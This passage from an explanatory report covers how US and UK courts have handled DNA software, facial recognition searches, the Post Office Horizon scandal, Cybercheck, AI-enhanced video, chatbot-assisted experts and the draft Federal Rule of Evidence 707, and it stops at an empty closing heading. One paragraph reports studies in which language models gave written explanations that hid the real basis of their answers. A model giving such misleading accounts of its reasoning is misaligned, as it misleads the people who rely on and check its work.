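The judges were less careful in describing the number. Leaving the other evidence aside, they wrote, "it would be unusual if this DNA contained no DNA contributed from Gissantaner". But the ratio shows that the data would be unusual if he had contributed nothing. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy, although the judges went on to explain that other facts affect how likely he is to have contributed. The Third Circuit quoted the sentence in 2026 and applied it to Anderson. It also wrote that a "positive" likelihood ratio points towards the suspect, but all likelihood ratios are positive, and only those above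 1 point towards the suspect.

The Sixth Circuit ruled before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, whose drafters criticised judges for leaving doubts about an expert's data and methods to the jury. The court's remark that concerns about the laboratory's data "were for the jury, not the court" now looks open to challenge. But the court also found that the laboratory had applied the method reliably, so the new wording might not have changed the outcome. After the amendment took effect, the Third Circuit agreed with "substantially all" of the Sixth Circuit's points.

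### Why face searches escape the judge's check

Facial recognition rarely gets even this much scrutiny in court, because prosecutors seldom offer the search as evidence and instead offer the identification that came after it. If Robert Williams had gone to trial in Detroit, prosecutors could have called the security contractor who picked his photo and shown the jury the still from the shop. Rule 702 applies to expert opinions that a party offers, so the judge would not have had to ask how often the software lists an innocent person as a possible match.

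Clare Garvie writes in a 2023 article for NACDL, the defence lawyers' association, that courts have done little to scrutinise facial recognition in more than 20 years because it is treated only as an investigative lead. This helps defendants in one way, since jurors don't hear about a "93 percent match" that they would probably misunderstand. But jurors who don't know about the match may take the witness's identification for independent evidence.

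A judge can examine the identification itself. In New York, a defendant can ask for a Wade hearing on whether police steered the witness towards him. Garvie describes *People v. Gomez*, in which police used a face search only as a lead, then sent a video of the crime to an officer who had previously arrested the man the search had found. The court granted a hearing on whether sending the officer the video was too suggestive.

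A hearing on a photo lineup examines what police did with the witness, not whether the software works. If police showed the witness six similar photos and said nothing to encourage a choice, the lineup would probably pass, even if the suspect was included only because software had flagged him as a lookalike.

Such a hearing also might not reveal what police did to the picture before the search. Garvie reports that police have pasted another person's open eyes over a suspect's closed ones, and replaced an open mouth with the lower half of a face from the internet, so the software searches partly for somebody else's features. She suggests that defence lawyers ask about facial recognition whenever identity is in dispute and the police had a picture. Even if a judge grants the request, the records may be gone, because few agencies have rules requiring officers to keep them.

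### Who may read the source code?

Defence lawyers who know that the police used software still need to find out how it reached its answer. Disputes over DNA programs have centred on the source code, the instructions that programmers write for the computer. Published articles may describe the method correctly while the code does something slightly different.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered that the defence be given access to TrueAllele's code. Prosecutors had used the program to link Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, to a gun and a ski mask. Its owner, Cybergenetics, had offered to let his experts inspect the code on strict terms, including a $1 million penalty for mishandling it. The court instead granted access under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. The judges said the defence needed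 a real opportunity to test new software before the trial court decided whether it was reliable, and noted that reviewers had found faults in similar programs.

New York's highest court took a different view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield had been convicted of murder with the help of TrueAllele. His lawyers argued that the program was in effect his accuser, so he could not exercise his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him unless they could examine its code. The court rejected this argument because that right concerns statements by people, and Perlin had testified and answered the defence's questions. One judge, Jenny Rivera, thought the trial court should not have found the program generally accepted while its code remained unavailable, but she considered the mistake harmless given the other evidence.

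The court in Pickett's case considered what the defence needed before a hearing on reliability, while Wakefield's confrontation argument was about who counts as a witness at trial. But although Wakefield's lawyers could question Perlin about his assumptions and design choices, their questions would not reveal a programming mistake that he didn't know he had made.

Hunter Anderson's case shows what a court may accept in place of TrueAllele's code. Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with his ID. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on it, but TrueAllele then produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal the judge's ruling on the DNA evidence. His lawyers had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and a chance to run the program with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also analysed the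 data with five unrelated programs and got similar ratios.

The Third Circuit held that this was enough, writing that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". The agreement among the programs is good evidence that no major coding error in TrueAllele produced the result. The court's treatment of human error is less convincing. It repeated Perlin's estimate that the chance of error in the case was about one in 146 trillion, which can't include the chance that somebody mixed up two tubes. The judges dismissed concerns about the state laboratory's work as speculation because Anderson had not challenged that work before his appeal.

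### What inspection has found

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA mixture program that New York City's medical examiner developed and used, is the clearest example of code differing from its published description. A Brooklyn judge excluded its results in 2015 in *People v. Collins*, while other judges admitted them. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the program's code to the defence in another case.

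Nathan Adams, a software engineer working for the defence, found that under certain conditions the program left a genetic location out of its calculation. The laboratory's published validation had not described this. The omission could raise or lower a suspect's ratio, depending on whether the evidence at that location pointed away from him or towards him. The laboratory maintained that the effect was small. Caproni made the code public in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, by which time the city had replaced FST with STRmix. In 2020 the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, still upheld FST as generally accepted, although only one laboratory had ever used it.

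In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, acknowledged that coding mistakes in STRmix had affected results in about 60 criminal cases. The developers called the mistakes minor and corrected them. Cybergenetics' change log also lists bug fixes for TrueAllele.

None of these errors is known to have led to an innocent person's conviction, but they show that a program can pass validation and go into use before anyone notices a fault. A validation study of a few hundred mixtures may never produce the unusual conditions in which the fault occurs, while someone reading the code may notice the instruction that causes it. Code review can't replace validation, though, because only tests on known samples can establish whether the program's assumptions about real DNA are correct.

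### The trade-secret argument

Cybergenetics argues that its code is a trade secret, which a competitor could copy if it leaked. It also argues that disclosure would achieve little, because anyone can test the program on known samples without seeing the code. In Pickett's case, Perlin pointed out that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code. At ten lines an hour, a reviewer would need about eight and a half years of full-time work to read it.

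An expert with a searchable copy does not have to read every line, though, and can go straight to the parts that remove data or calculate the ratio and test them separately. The estimate is a better reason to let experts use proper tools than to refuse them access.

Courts can also let the defence see a secret while protecting it from wider disclosure. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania let defence experts see TrueAllele's code under a protective order. One of those experts, who also testified for Anderson, would have liked more access than he got. The Third Circuit observed that he had not linked anything he saw in Ellis's case to an error in Anderson's.

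Anderson's lawyers relied on an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. But the average doesn't show how many errors TrueAllele has, and most programming errors would never affect a likelihood ratio. The judges were right that the average alone couldn't discredit the result. Still, lawyers have difficulty identifying a specific error in code they haven't been allowed to read.

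Vendors differ in how much they keep secret. Anyone can read EuroForMix's code, and Gissantaner's lawyers did not complain on appeal about their access to STRmix's code. Krane told Neff that developers were unlikely to submit to truly independent review unless courts or government buyers insisted on it. Police laboratories are major customers for these programs, so they could make independent review a condition of purchase, and then each defendant would not have to fight for it.

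Secrecy also affects facial recognition. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* reports that some developers make their customers sign non-disclosure agreements. A police department that has signed one may have promised to withhold information that a defendant needs.

### Asking for the other faces

The candidate list may be the most useful document in a facial recognition case. If another man on it looks more like the person in the video and lives near the scene, a defence lawyer can show the jury that man's picture without understanding how the software works.

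Willie Lynch, the Jacksonville man convicted of selling crack cocaine, never got to do that. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant. But a defendant who raises the issue after conviction has to show a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the result. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), he could not meet that standard without the missing photos. The Florida appeal court also noted that the jurors had been able to compare Lynch with the officers' photo themselves.

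Francisco Arteaga made his request before trial, which made it easier to win. On the day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with his pistol. A state police investigator searched for the robber's face, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to New York City's police. An officer there took several stills from it, ran a search and returned Arteaga's old booking photo as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him from a set of photos, although one employee had not been there during the robbery.

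Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey and had been visiting relatives north of New York City that day. He said a family friend had seen him there, but she died of COVID-19 before she could confirm it. His lawyer asked for the software's name, error rates and source code, the analyst's qualifications, and details of the photo database and any edits to the stills.

The trial judge refused the defence's request for the material in May 2022. Thirteen months later an appeal court ordered prosecutors to provide it, citing an earlier New Jersey ruling on new technology. Judge Hany Mawla wrote that a defendant "must have the tools to impeach the State's case". He reasoned that the technology was so new that nobody could judge whether the information would help Arteaga until the defence had seen it.

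Prosecutors did not appeal, but they told Arteaga they couldn't supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then he had been in jail for nearly four years. He had two children, and he pleaded guilty instead of waiting for a trial. He was released that November.

His innocence has not been established. Two witnesses picked him out, one of whom had seen the robber, and his guilty plea is also evidence against him. But the appeal court ordered an examination of the search that led police to him, and that examination has never taken place, so nobody outside the police knows how good the match was or who else was on the list.

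The ruling still applies to other cases in New Jersey. More than a year later, Tamar Lerer, who heads the forensic science unit at the state's public defender's office, said defence lawyers were still not receiving the information. When they asked for it, she said, prosecutors told them to subpoena it themselves.

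## What has happened when courts were offered other software and AI outputs?

Defendants in facial recognition cases often can't get the records of a system someone else controls. People who ran British post offices had the same problem with an accounting program, and courts convicted hundreds of them.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most of the Post Office's branches, and their contracts made them liable for money missing from the accounts. In the late 1990s the Post Office began installing Horizon, a conventional, non-AI accounting system built by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded repayment, and because it could bring its own prosecutions, it was often the investigator and prosecutor as well as the supposed victim.

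More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). That is about seven times as many a year. The increase was a reason to suspect Horizon, the new software, but anyone who trusted it could conclude that it was detecting thefts that the old accounts had not shown.

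English courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments work properly unless evidence shows otherwise. Parliament reversed this for computers in 1984. As Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred computer records unless the side offering them could show, among other things, that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made them inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought the test was impractical for large systems and believed that people would usually notice computer errors. A New York judge had similarly believed in 1988 that a badly performed DNA test would give no result. The Law Gazette reports that the commission expected the old presumption to "work fairly". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999.

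*Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that after the repeal, the defendant again had to show that the computer was not working. Prosecutors still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, and a defendant who produced real evidence of a fault could make them prove that the system worked. But a subpostmaster could usually see only that the accounts did not balance. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, which contained evidence of the cause. Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

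It is unclear how much the presumption itself contributed. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, there is no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Its main effect may have been to spare prosecutors from preparing proof that Horizon worked. The old test might not have saved Misra, since a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution at her trial and could presumably have vouched for the system. The Post Office's failure to disclose known bugs probably did at least as much damage as the presumption.

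Courts began overturning the convictions after 555 subpostmasters sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that 39 convictions were unsafe. The Justice Gap reports that prosecutors had used Horizon evidence against 736 people, so clearing them one at a time would have taken years. Parliament instead passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions at once on 24 May 2024. It did not examine each case, so not everyone counted in the total has been individually shown to be innocent.

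Some people waited much longer. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that a woman whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 did not receive the letter overturning her conviction until February 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Baroness Kidron and Lord Beamish during the 2024 Parliament* (2026). The Act also left out about 100 prosecutions that the government's benefits department had brought with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 critics were still complaining about how slowly the department was reviewing them, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

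Reform of the presumption has also been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A year later the government had not changed the law, and Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* that would simply reinstate section 69. By the time of the debate on 10 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she had redrafted the amendment, and the presumption was still in force. Lord Beamish complained that the government had put the review in the "too hard to deal with" category. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, said in the debate that he thought she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation.

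A procedural rule could require prosecutors to hand over a system's error logs early. That might have helped Misra more than a certificate that Horizon worked. But the rule would leave in place the presumption that computers work correctly, and Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" at a time when AI systems produce plausible errors. Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. The woman convicted in that case had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

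### Cybercheck's location reports

American prosecutors introducing a new forensic tool can't rely on a presumption like the English one, but the effect can be similar if the defence doesn't object. Juries in two Ohio murder trials heard results from Cybercheck, a tool whose workings no court had examined.

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck reports to police for as little as $309 a case. The software supposedly searched public internet data, linked a person's email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile", and found which wireless networks that profile had contacted. It could then place a suspect near a crime that had happened years earlier. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, vouched for it in court. Specialists at the SANS Institute, a security training company, reviewed the reports for Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder*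 (2024). They said an analyst would normally need the device, the network's logs or an intercepted signal to learn about such a connection, and none of these is public.

In August 2020 gunmen in Akron, Ohio, opened fire on two adults getting out of a car and killed a 20-month-old boy inside it. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but phone records and a search of Google's location data did not place him at the scene. Two years later a report from the software tool Cybercheck placed him there with "93.13 percent accuracy". His lawyer noticed that the report was for 20 August, but the shooting had happened on 2 August. Cybercheck then produced a second report with the right date and the same networks, time of day and accuracy figure. The company stood by both reports, saying that a person can be in the same place on different days.

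The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with Mosher's testimony. He told one jury that only one of about 2,900 searches had given a wrong location. Cybercheck's reported accuracy was 97.25% in a Texas case and 98.2% in another Akron case. Even at 98.2%, about 52 of 2,900 searches would be expected to give wrong answers. If his count was right, the percentages can't have been the chance that a location was correct. Nobody could find out what they did mean, because Cybercheck did not keep the data behind its conclusions. Mosher said there was too much to store.

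Some customers who checked Cybercheck's results were disappointed. Ohio's state investigators submitted more than a dozen cases. In one, Cybercheck linked an email address to a suspect, but the email provider told the investigators that the address had never existed.

Mosher testified that the tool had never been peer-reviewed, then said in a later case that the University of Saskatchewan had reviewed it. When the judge asked for the study, Mosher sent a 47-page document that appeared to be instructions for using the software. The university said it had not created the document and that its research for the company was never peer-reviewed, according to an NBC News report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

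Judges who examined Cybercheck closely tended to exclude it. In 2023 a New York judge found that prosecutors had not shown it to be reliable or well accepted. In Texas, prosecutors withdrew it halfway through a Daubert hearing because nobody could find the printer that the suspect's profile had supposedly contacted. They did so before the defence could question Mosher. In Mendoza's case, prosecutors withdrew it two days before a Daubert hearing.

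Two Ohio judges who excluded evidence from the software were reversed on appeal, for reasons unrelated to whether it worked. In Javion Rankin's murder case, the judge barred the report after prosecutors couldn't get the software from Mosher, as the judge had ordered them to. But the judge had also used Google to try to reproduce the report's results, and the Ohio Court of Appeals held in *State v. Rankin* (2024) that a trial judge may not investigate the facts independently. In *State v. Carr* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals found that the trial judge had acted too hastily by giving prosecutors 48 hours to produce the software, when a delay, a subpoena to Mosher or a Daubert hearing might have been enough. The defence had not asked for a Daubert hearing.

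The judges in Carr also saw an argument that Cybercheck's code was "reasonably available" to prosecutors, even though a private company held it, because the software was available only to law enforcement. They did not decide the question, but the argument could help other defendants.

None of this establishes that Cybercheck helped convict an innocent person. Mendoza pleaded guilty after prosecutors abandoned the report, and the Texas defendant was convicted without Cybercheck evidence. An appeal court upheld the two convictions by jurors who had heard such evidence.

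### AI-enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defendant wanted the jury to see a video enhanced by AI. Joshua Puloka was charged with murdering three people in a 2021 shooting at a bar near Seattle, and said he had fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The jury was going to see the original video anyway, but it was blurred, and a defence expert had sharpened it with Topaz Video AI, a program popular with film-makers.

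Older editing methods can brighten a picture or enlarge the pixels it already has. A program like Topaz is trained on other videos to predict missing detail, based on what sharp footage usually looks like. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the program supplied roughly 15 of every 16. The result may look more convincing than the original while containing no new information about the shooting. If a blurred hand could be holding a gun or a phone, the program may draw either one sharply.

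Judge Leroy McCullough had to apply the Frye test, which Washington uses, and the result depended on whose acceptance of the tool counted. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* describes how he chose forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it, over the film industry, which had. His choice seems right, because film-makers want a picture to look good and rarely need to know whether a particular pixel is accurate. McCullough excluded the video, objecting to the program's "opaque methods" of determining what the picture should contain, as Gizmodo reports. He also feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the program worked.

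### Chatbots and expert witnesses

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute in upstate New York over how a trustee had managed a family trust. An expert who had estimated the beneficiary's losses testified that he had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculations. He could not remember what he had asked it, say which sources it had used, or explain how it arrived at its answer.

Judge Jonathan Schopf, who was hearing the case without a jury, tried a similar calculation himself. He asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He did not accept the expert's figure for the losses. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it and that it should go through a Frye hearing first.

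The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in many damages claims. But a calculation with fixed data should give one answer, so the differences suggest that Copilot was using different data each time or not simply calculating. A bigger problem was that nobody could repeat the expert's check without knowing what he had asked. Schopf's test showed that Copilot's answers varied, but not whether the expert's result was right. Schopf's method also resembles the Google searches that got the judge in Rankin's case reversed.

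In 2025, federal judges deciding whether to admit expert testimony considered what the experts had used chatbots for. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota judge excluded a Stanford misinformation expert's declaration because it cited nonexistent academic articles generated by GPT-4o. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a New York judge allowed testimony about an allegedly defective tool from an expert who had consulted ChatGPT after writing his report, to confirm conclusions he had reached from his own experience.

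Ferlito shows that using AI doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the court admitted the expert's opinion, not ChatGPT's. Rulings that admit a chatbot's own conclusion as proof of a disputed fact are hard to find. The clearest recent approval of computer-generated conclusions is still the Third Circuit's 2026 decision on TrueAllele, a program built for one task and tested on it many times.

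### An AI victim and a fake witness

Disclosing that something is AI-generated doesn't always prevent it from misleading a judge. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey, with an imitation of his voice, forgave Horcasitas in words Pelkey's sister had written. The judge knew the likeness was artificial, but he called the presentation genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from Pelkey's heart. He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years.

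On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence, as Brown reports in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026). The court accepted the genuine recordings of Pelkey in the video but found the artificial part too unreliable, because it presented the sister's imagined words as his. The court couldn't say exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Forgiveness might have made the judge more lenient, but seeing and hearing the dead man could have made the loss more vivid. Horcasitas got the sentence thrown out even though his lawyer had not objected at the time, which usually makes an appeal much harder.

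The sister could have told the judge in her own voice what she thought her brother would have said, and the judge would have known that the opinion was hers. Utah prosecutors want to use an AI imitation of a murdered woman's voice at another sentencing, and the defence is trying to stop them, according to KSL's *Tech experts warn against using AI clone of murdered woman's voice*.

Some AI outputs are offered to courts as real recordings. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice and repeated facial movements, concluded that the video was a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of a real person), and threw out the case. In England, police are investigating a Derbyshire officer on suspicion of using AI to produce evidence in several cases,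 according to a Sunday Times report relayed by PCWPlus' *AI-jal készülhettek rendőrségi bizonyítékok Nagy-Britanniában*.

When a recording is suspected to be fake, the dispute is about authentication, and the court needs to know whether the recorded event happened. With Mendoza's report and Puloka's video, the courts needed to know whether the software's conclusions were reliable. Authentication could not settle those disputes, because nobody doubted that the report came from Cybercheck and the video from Topaz. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has therefore drafted separate federal rules for the two problems.

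### How AI systems differ from DNA software

Chatbots and other language models build an answer one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The DNA programs STRmix and TrueAllele also rely on random sampling, so repeated runs give slightly different likelihood ratios, but laboratories can measure this variation on samples with known contributors. For a calculation like the one in Weber, a current language model can write a short program that the other side can read and run without using the model again, but this doesn't help when the question is whether a blurred object is a gun.

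Updates are a more serious obstacle to repeating an AI result. Companies run the most widely used models on their own servers and regularly change or retire them. An expert who consulted a chatbot in 2024 may be unable to use the same version at a trial in 2026, even with a perfect record of the question. DNA programs change too, and sometimes must, to correct coding errors like those in Queensland. But a laboratory can record which version it used, keep a copy and test a new version before switching. A party could do the same with an AI model that can be downloaded.

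The wording of a question can also change a language model's answer. "How fast was the blue car speeding?" assumes the car was speeding, while "Estimate the blue car's speed" does not. Changing STRmix's settings can have a similar effect, as it did in the California drug case. A laboratory can choose those settings before it sees the evidence, but there are far more ways to word a question. A lawyer who tries twenty wordings and submits the most favorable answer may leave no record of the others.

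Language models can also explain their answers, but the explanation may misdescribe how the model reached them. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other plausible grounds instead. Anthropic's researchers reported similar omissions in newer models in 2025. An explanation like this could persuade a jury without helping it check the result. DNA software prints weights and ratios that come from the calculation itself, rather than a justification written afterward, though the published description of a calculation can differ from the code, as it did with New York's FST program.

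Both kinds of system can fail when people use them on tasks far from those in the tests. For a DNA mixture, experts can at least describe how far the task is from the tests. Gissantaner's supposed share of the DNA was 7%, for example, and PCAST's limit was 20%. General-purpose models have no comparable scale. A model's high score on mathematics problems is little evidence of how well it can estimate a man's height from a dark video. Likewise, McCullough couldn't infer from Topaz's popularity with film-makers how often the software turns a blurred phone into a gun.

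## What rules for AI evidence have been proposed, and where do they stand?

In *Puloka* and *Weber*, experts presented the AI output, so the judges had an established test to apply. American evidence law is less clear about AI output presented without an expert. For example, a shopkeeper might upload footage of a robbery and a photo of the defendant to ChatGPT, then tell the jury that ChatGPT identified them as the same man. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely forbids this kind of testimony.

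### How AI output can avoid Rule 702

If an expert relied on the same answer from ChatGPT, the judge would have to decide under Rule 702 whether the method was reliable. The shopkeeper isn't an expert, but a judge might stop him under Rule 701, which bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge. He could reply that he has no opinion of his own and is only reporting the program's answer.

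The hearsay rule may not stop him either. It generally prevents a witness from repeating what someone said outside court as proof that it is true, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the absent speaker. Furman reports that his committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI, since nobody can cross-examine software. A certificate under Rule 902(13) covers only authenticity, not reliability.

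A party might therefore find a weak AI result easier to use without an expert than with one. The committee drafted Rule 707 to remove that advantage.

### The 2025 draft and the 2026 redraft

The draft that the committee published in August 2025 was short. It applied when a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, and the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony if a person had given it. The evidence then had to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The committee reworked the draft in May 2026 after reading the public comments:

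| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of "artificial intelligence", with a definition |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702(a)–(d) | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert to show reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required, with exceptions |
| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the committee's note | Required by the rule |
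| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee wanted to make clear that the rule doesn't cover emails, faxes or data copied from a phone. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. She argued that an exact copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert to explain it, but that an AI tool that then looks for patterns in the data or infers relationships between people is doing an expert's work.

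The new wording could leave out some software that ought to be covered. The redraft uses a 2020 federal law's definition of AI, which covers systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The Post Office's Horizon program probably wouldn't qualify. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor involved with the rule from the beginning, suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions". That phrase would exclude emails without requiring a judge to decide whether a program is AI, and it might well cover a shortfall that an accounting program calculated.

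The comments also disagreed about whether an expert should be compulsory. The committee considered three versions:

- A party would always need an expert to convince the judge that the output was reliable.
- A party would ordinarily need an expert for this, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could rely on other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate.
- A party would need an expert both to convince the judge and to testify at trial.

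Members preferred the version with exceptions. Requiring an expert at trial would have made the new rule almost pointless, because Rule 702 already applies when an expert presents an AI output.

Roth generally liked the redraft but thought the notice requirement should have an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not realise before trial that he will need an expert.

### What a judge would have to consider

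The committee wrote a note to go with the rule, as it did for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. It tells judges to expect to look at several matters:

- whether the input is good enough, including whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
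- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, for instance through a research licence
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose

Cybercheck would have failed on the records item alone. The item on access to the software is stricter than some courts have been with DNA software. In Hunter Anderson's case, the Third Circuit was satisfied even though the defence never got TrueAllele's code. Rule 707 would not have applied there, because experts presented the results. A judge could consider records, independent testing and access to the software under Rule 702, although its text mentions none of them.

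The note says that if a party can't explain how the process reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. A party relying on a face recognition network would probably need such an expert, because nobody can fully explain why the network gave two photos similar templates, but testers can count its false matches across millions of pairs. Most arguments about such systems would therefore probably be about how good the validation was.

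Some people wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines. One objection in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) was that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. For example, the requirement of "sufficient facts or data" is hard to apply to a face search, where the data could be the camera still, the gallery photos or the developer's training photos.

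The committee kept Rule 702's standards because an expert who relied on AI would otherwise have to satisfy two tests, one for the machine's output and another for her own opinion. That reason is sensible, and the list in the note partly explains how to apply those standards to AI. But the note is only guidance, so a judge could follow the rule's text without considering every item on the list.

### Would the rule encourage AI evidence without experts?

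Critics of the August draft feared that it would let AI conclusions reach juries with no expert involved. The Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise and limited government, supported the rule's goals but opposed its text. The foundation argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

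Roth answered this objection in a February 2026 comment letter, writing, "On the contrary, the status quo already allows this." She told the committee in May that a judge could already admit Cellebrite's analysis of a phone through an ordinary witness, without testing its reliability under Rule 702.

Roth is right about the gap, and an extra requirement can't make evidence easier to admit in a court that would have admitted it anyway. But some judges probably insist on an expert today, and under the August draft a party could have told them that the rules now expressly allowed AI evidence without one if it met the four requirements. The May redraft removes much of this risk by making an expert the normal way to meet those requirements.

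Under the redraft, jurors could still hear an AI output with no expert to explain it. The expert's job is to persuade the judge, and Roth pointed out that experts sometimes do this in writing, so the expert might never appear at the trial. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had already planned to warn judges about this difference between machines and human experts, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025).

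The current note suggests the opposing party could challenge the output with reports, data, its own expert or examples of inconsistent results. This could be unfair to a defendant, who might have to pay for an expert at trial when the prosecution doesn't need one. The note also suggests that the judge consider telling jurors not to assume an output is reliable just because a machine produced it. The experiments on jury instructions described earlier give little reason to expect such a warning to help much.

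### Is AI evidence without experts a real problem yet?

The committee held two public hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Only three supported the August draft without reservations, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department was among the opponents. Elizabeth Shapiro, its representative on the committee, said in May that the department would prefer to have no Rule 707. It thinks the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert has not yet arisen in court. It also worries that the rule could cover routinely accepted tools that combine AI with other technology. Shapiro did not think the exemption for facts that courts accept without proof would reliably protect those tools, because judges would apply it inconsistently.

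The department suggested that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties question witnesses and present evidence. But the rule doesn't require judges to do so, and it sets no standard of reliability for the output.

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, also opposed the rule. It called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). This is a good argument if judges treat every such analysis as expert testimony, whoever presents it. The committee worries that they may not, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly require them to.

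The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association disagreed with the department about the facts, saying that AI evidence was already being offered without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens, speaking for the federal defenders, said their lawyers were seeing it in their cases now.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, because federal prosecutors would have to do more work to get AI evidence admitted and defenders would have more ways to challenge it. Still, the defenders' reports deserve more weight than a lack of published rulings. If the rules give a defence lawyer no clear ground for objecting, the lawyer may not object, and there would be no ruling to publish. Other cases would end in guilty pleas, also without a ruling. But the defenders' reports don't show how common the problem is, and the judiciary surveyed judges about deepfakes instead.

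Rule 707 would also have done little for most of the people in the facial recognition cases, because they were jailed without a trial. The rule would be more useful if a police officer told a jury that software had matched the defendant's face, or if a prosecutor offered an AI summary of a seized phone's contents as evidence of who had been planning what.

### Where Rule 707 stands

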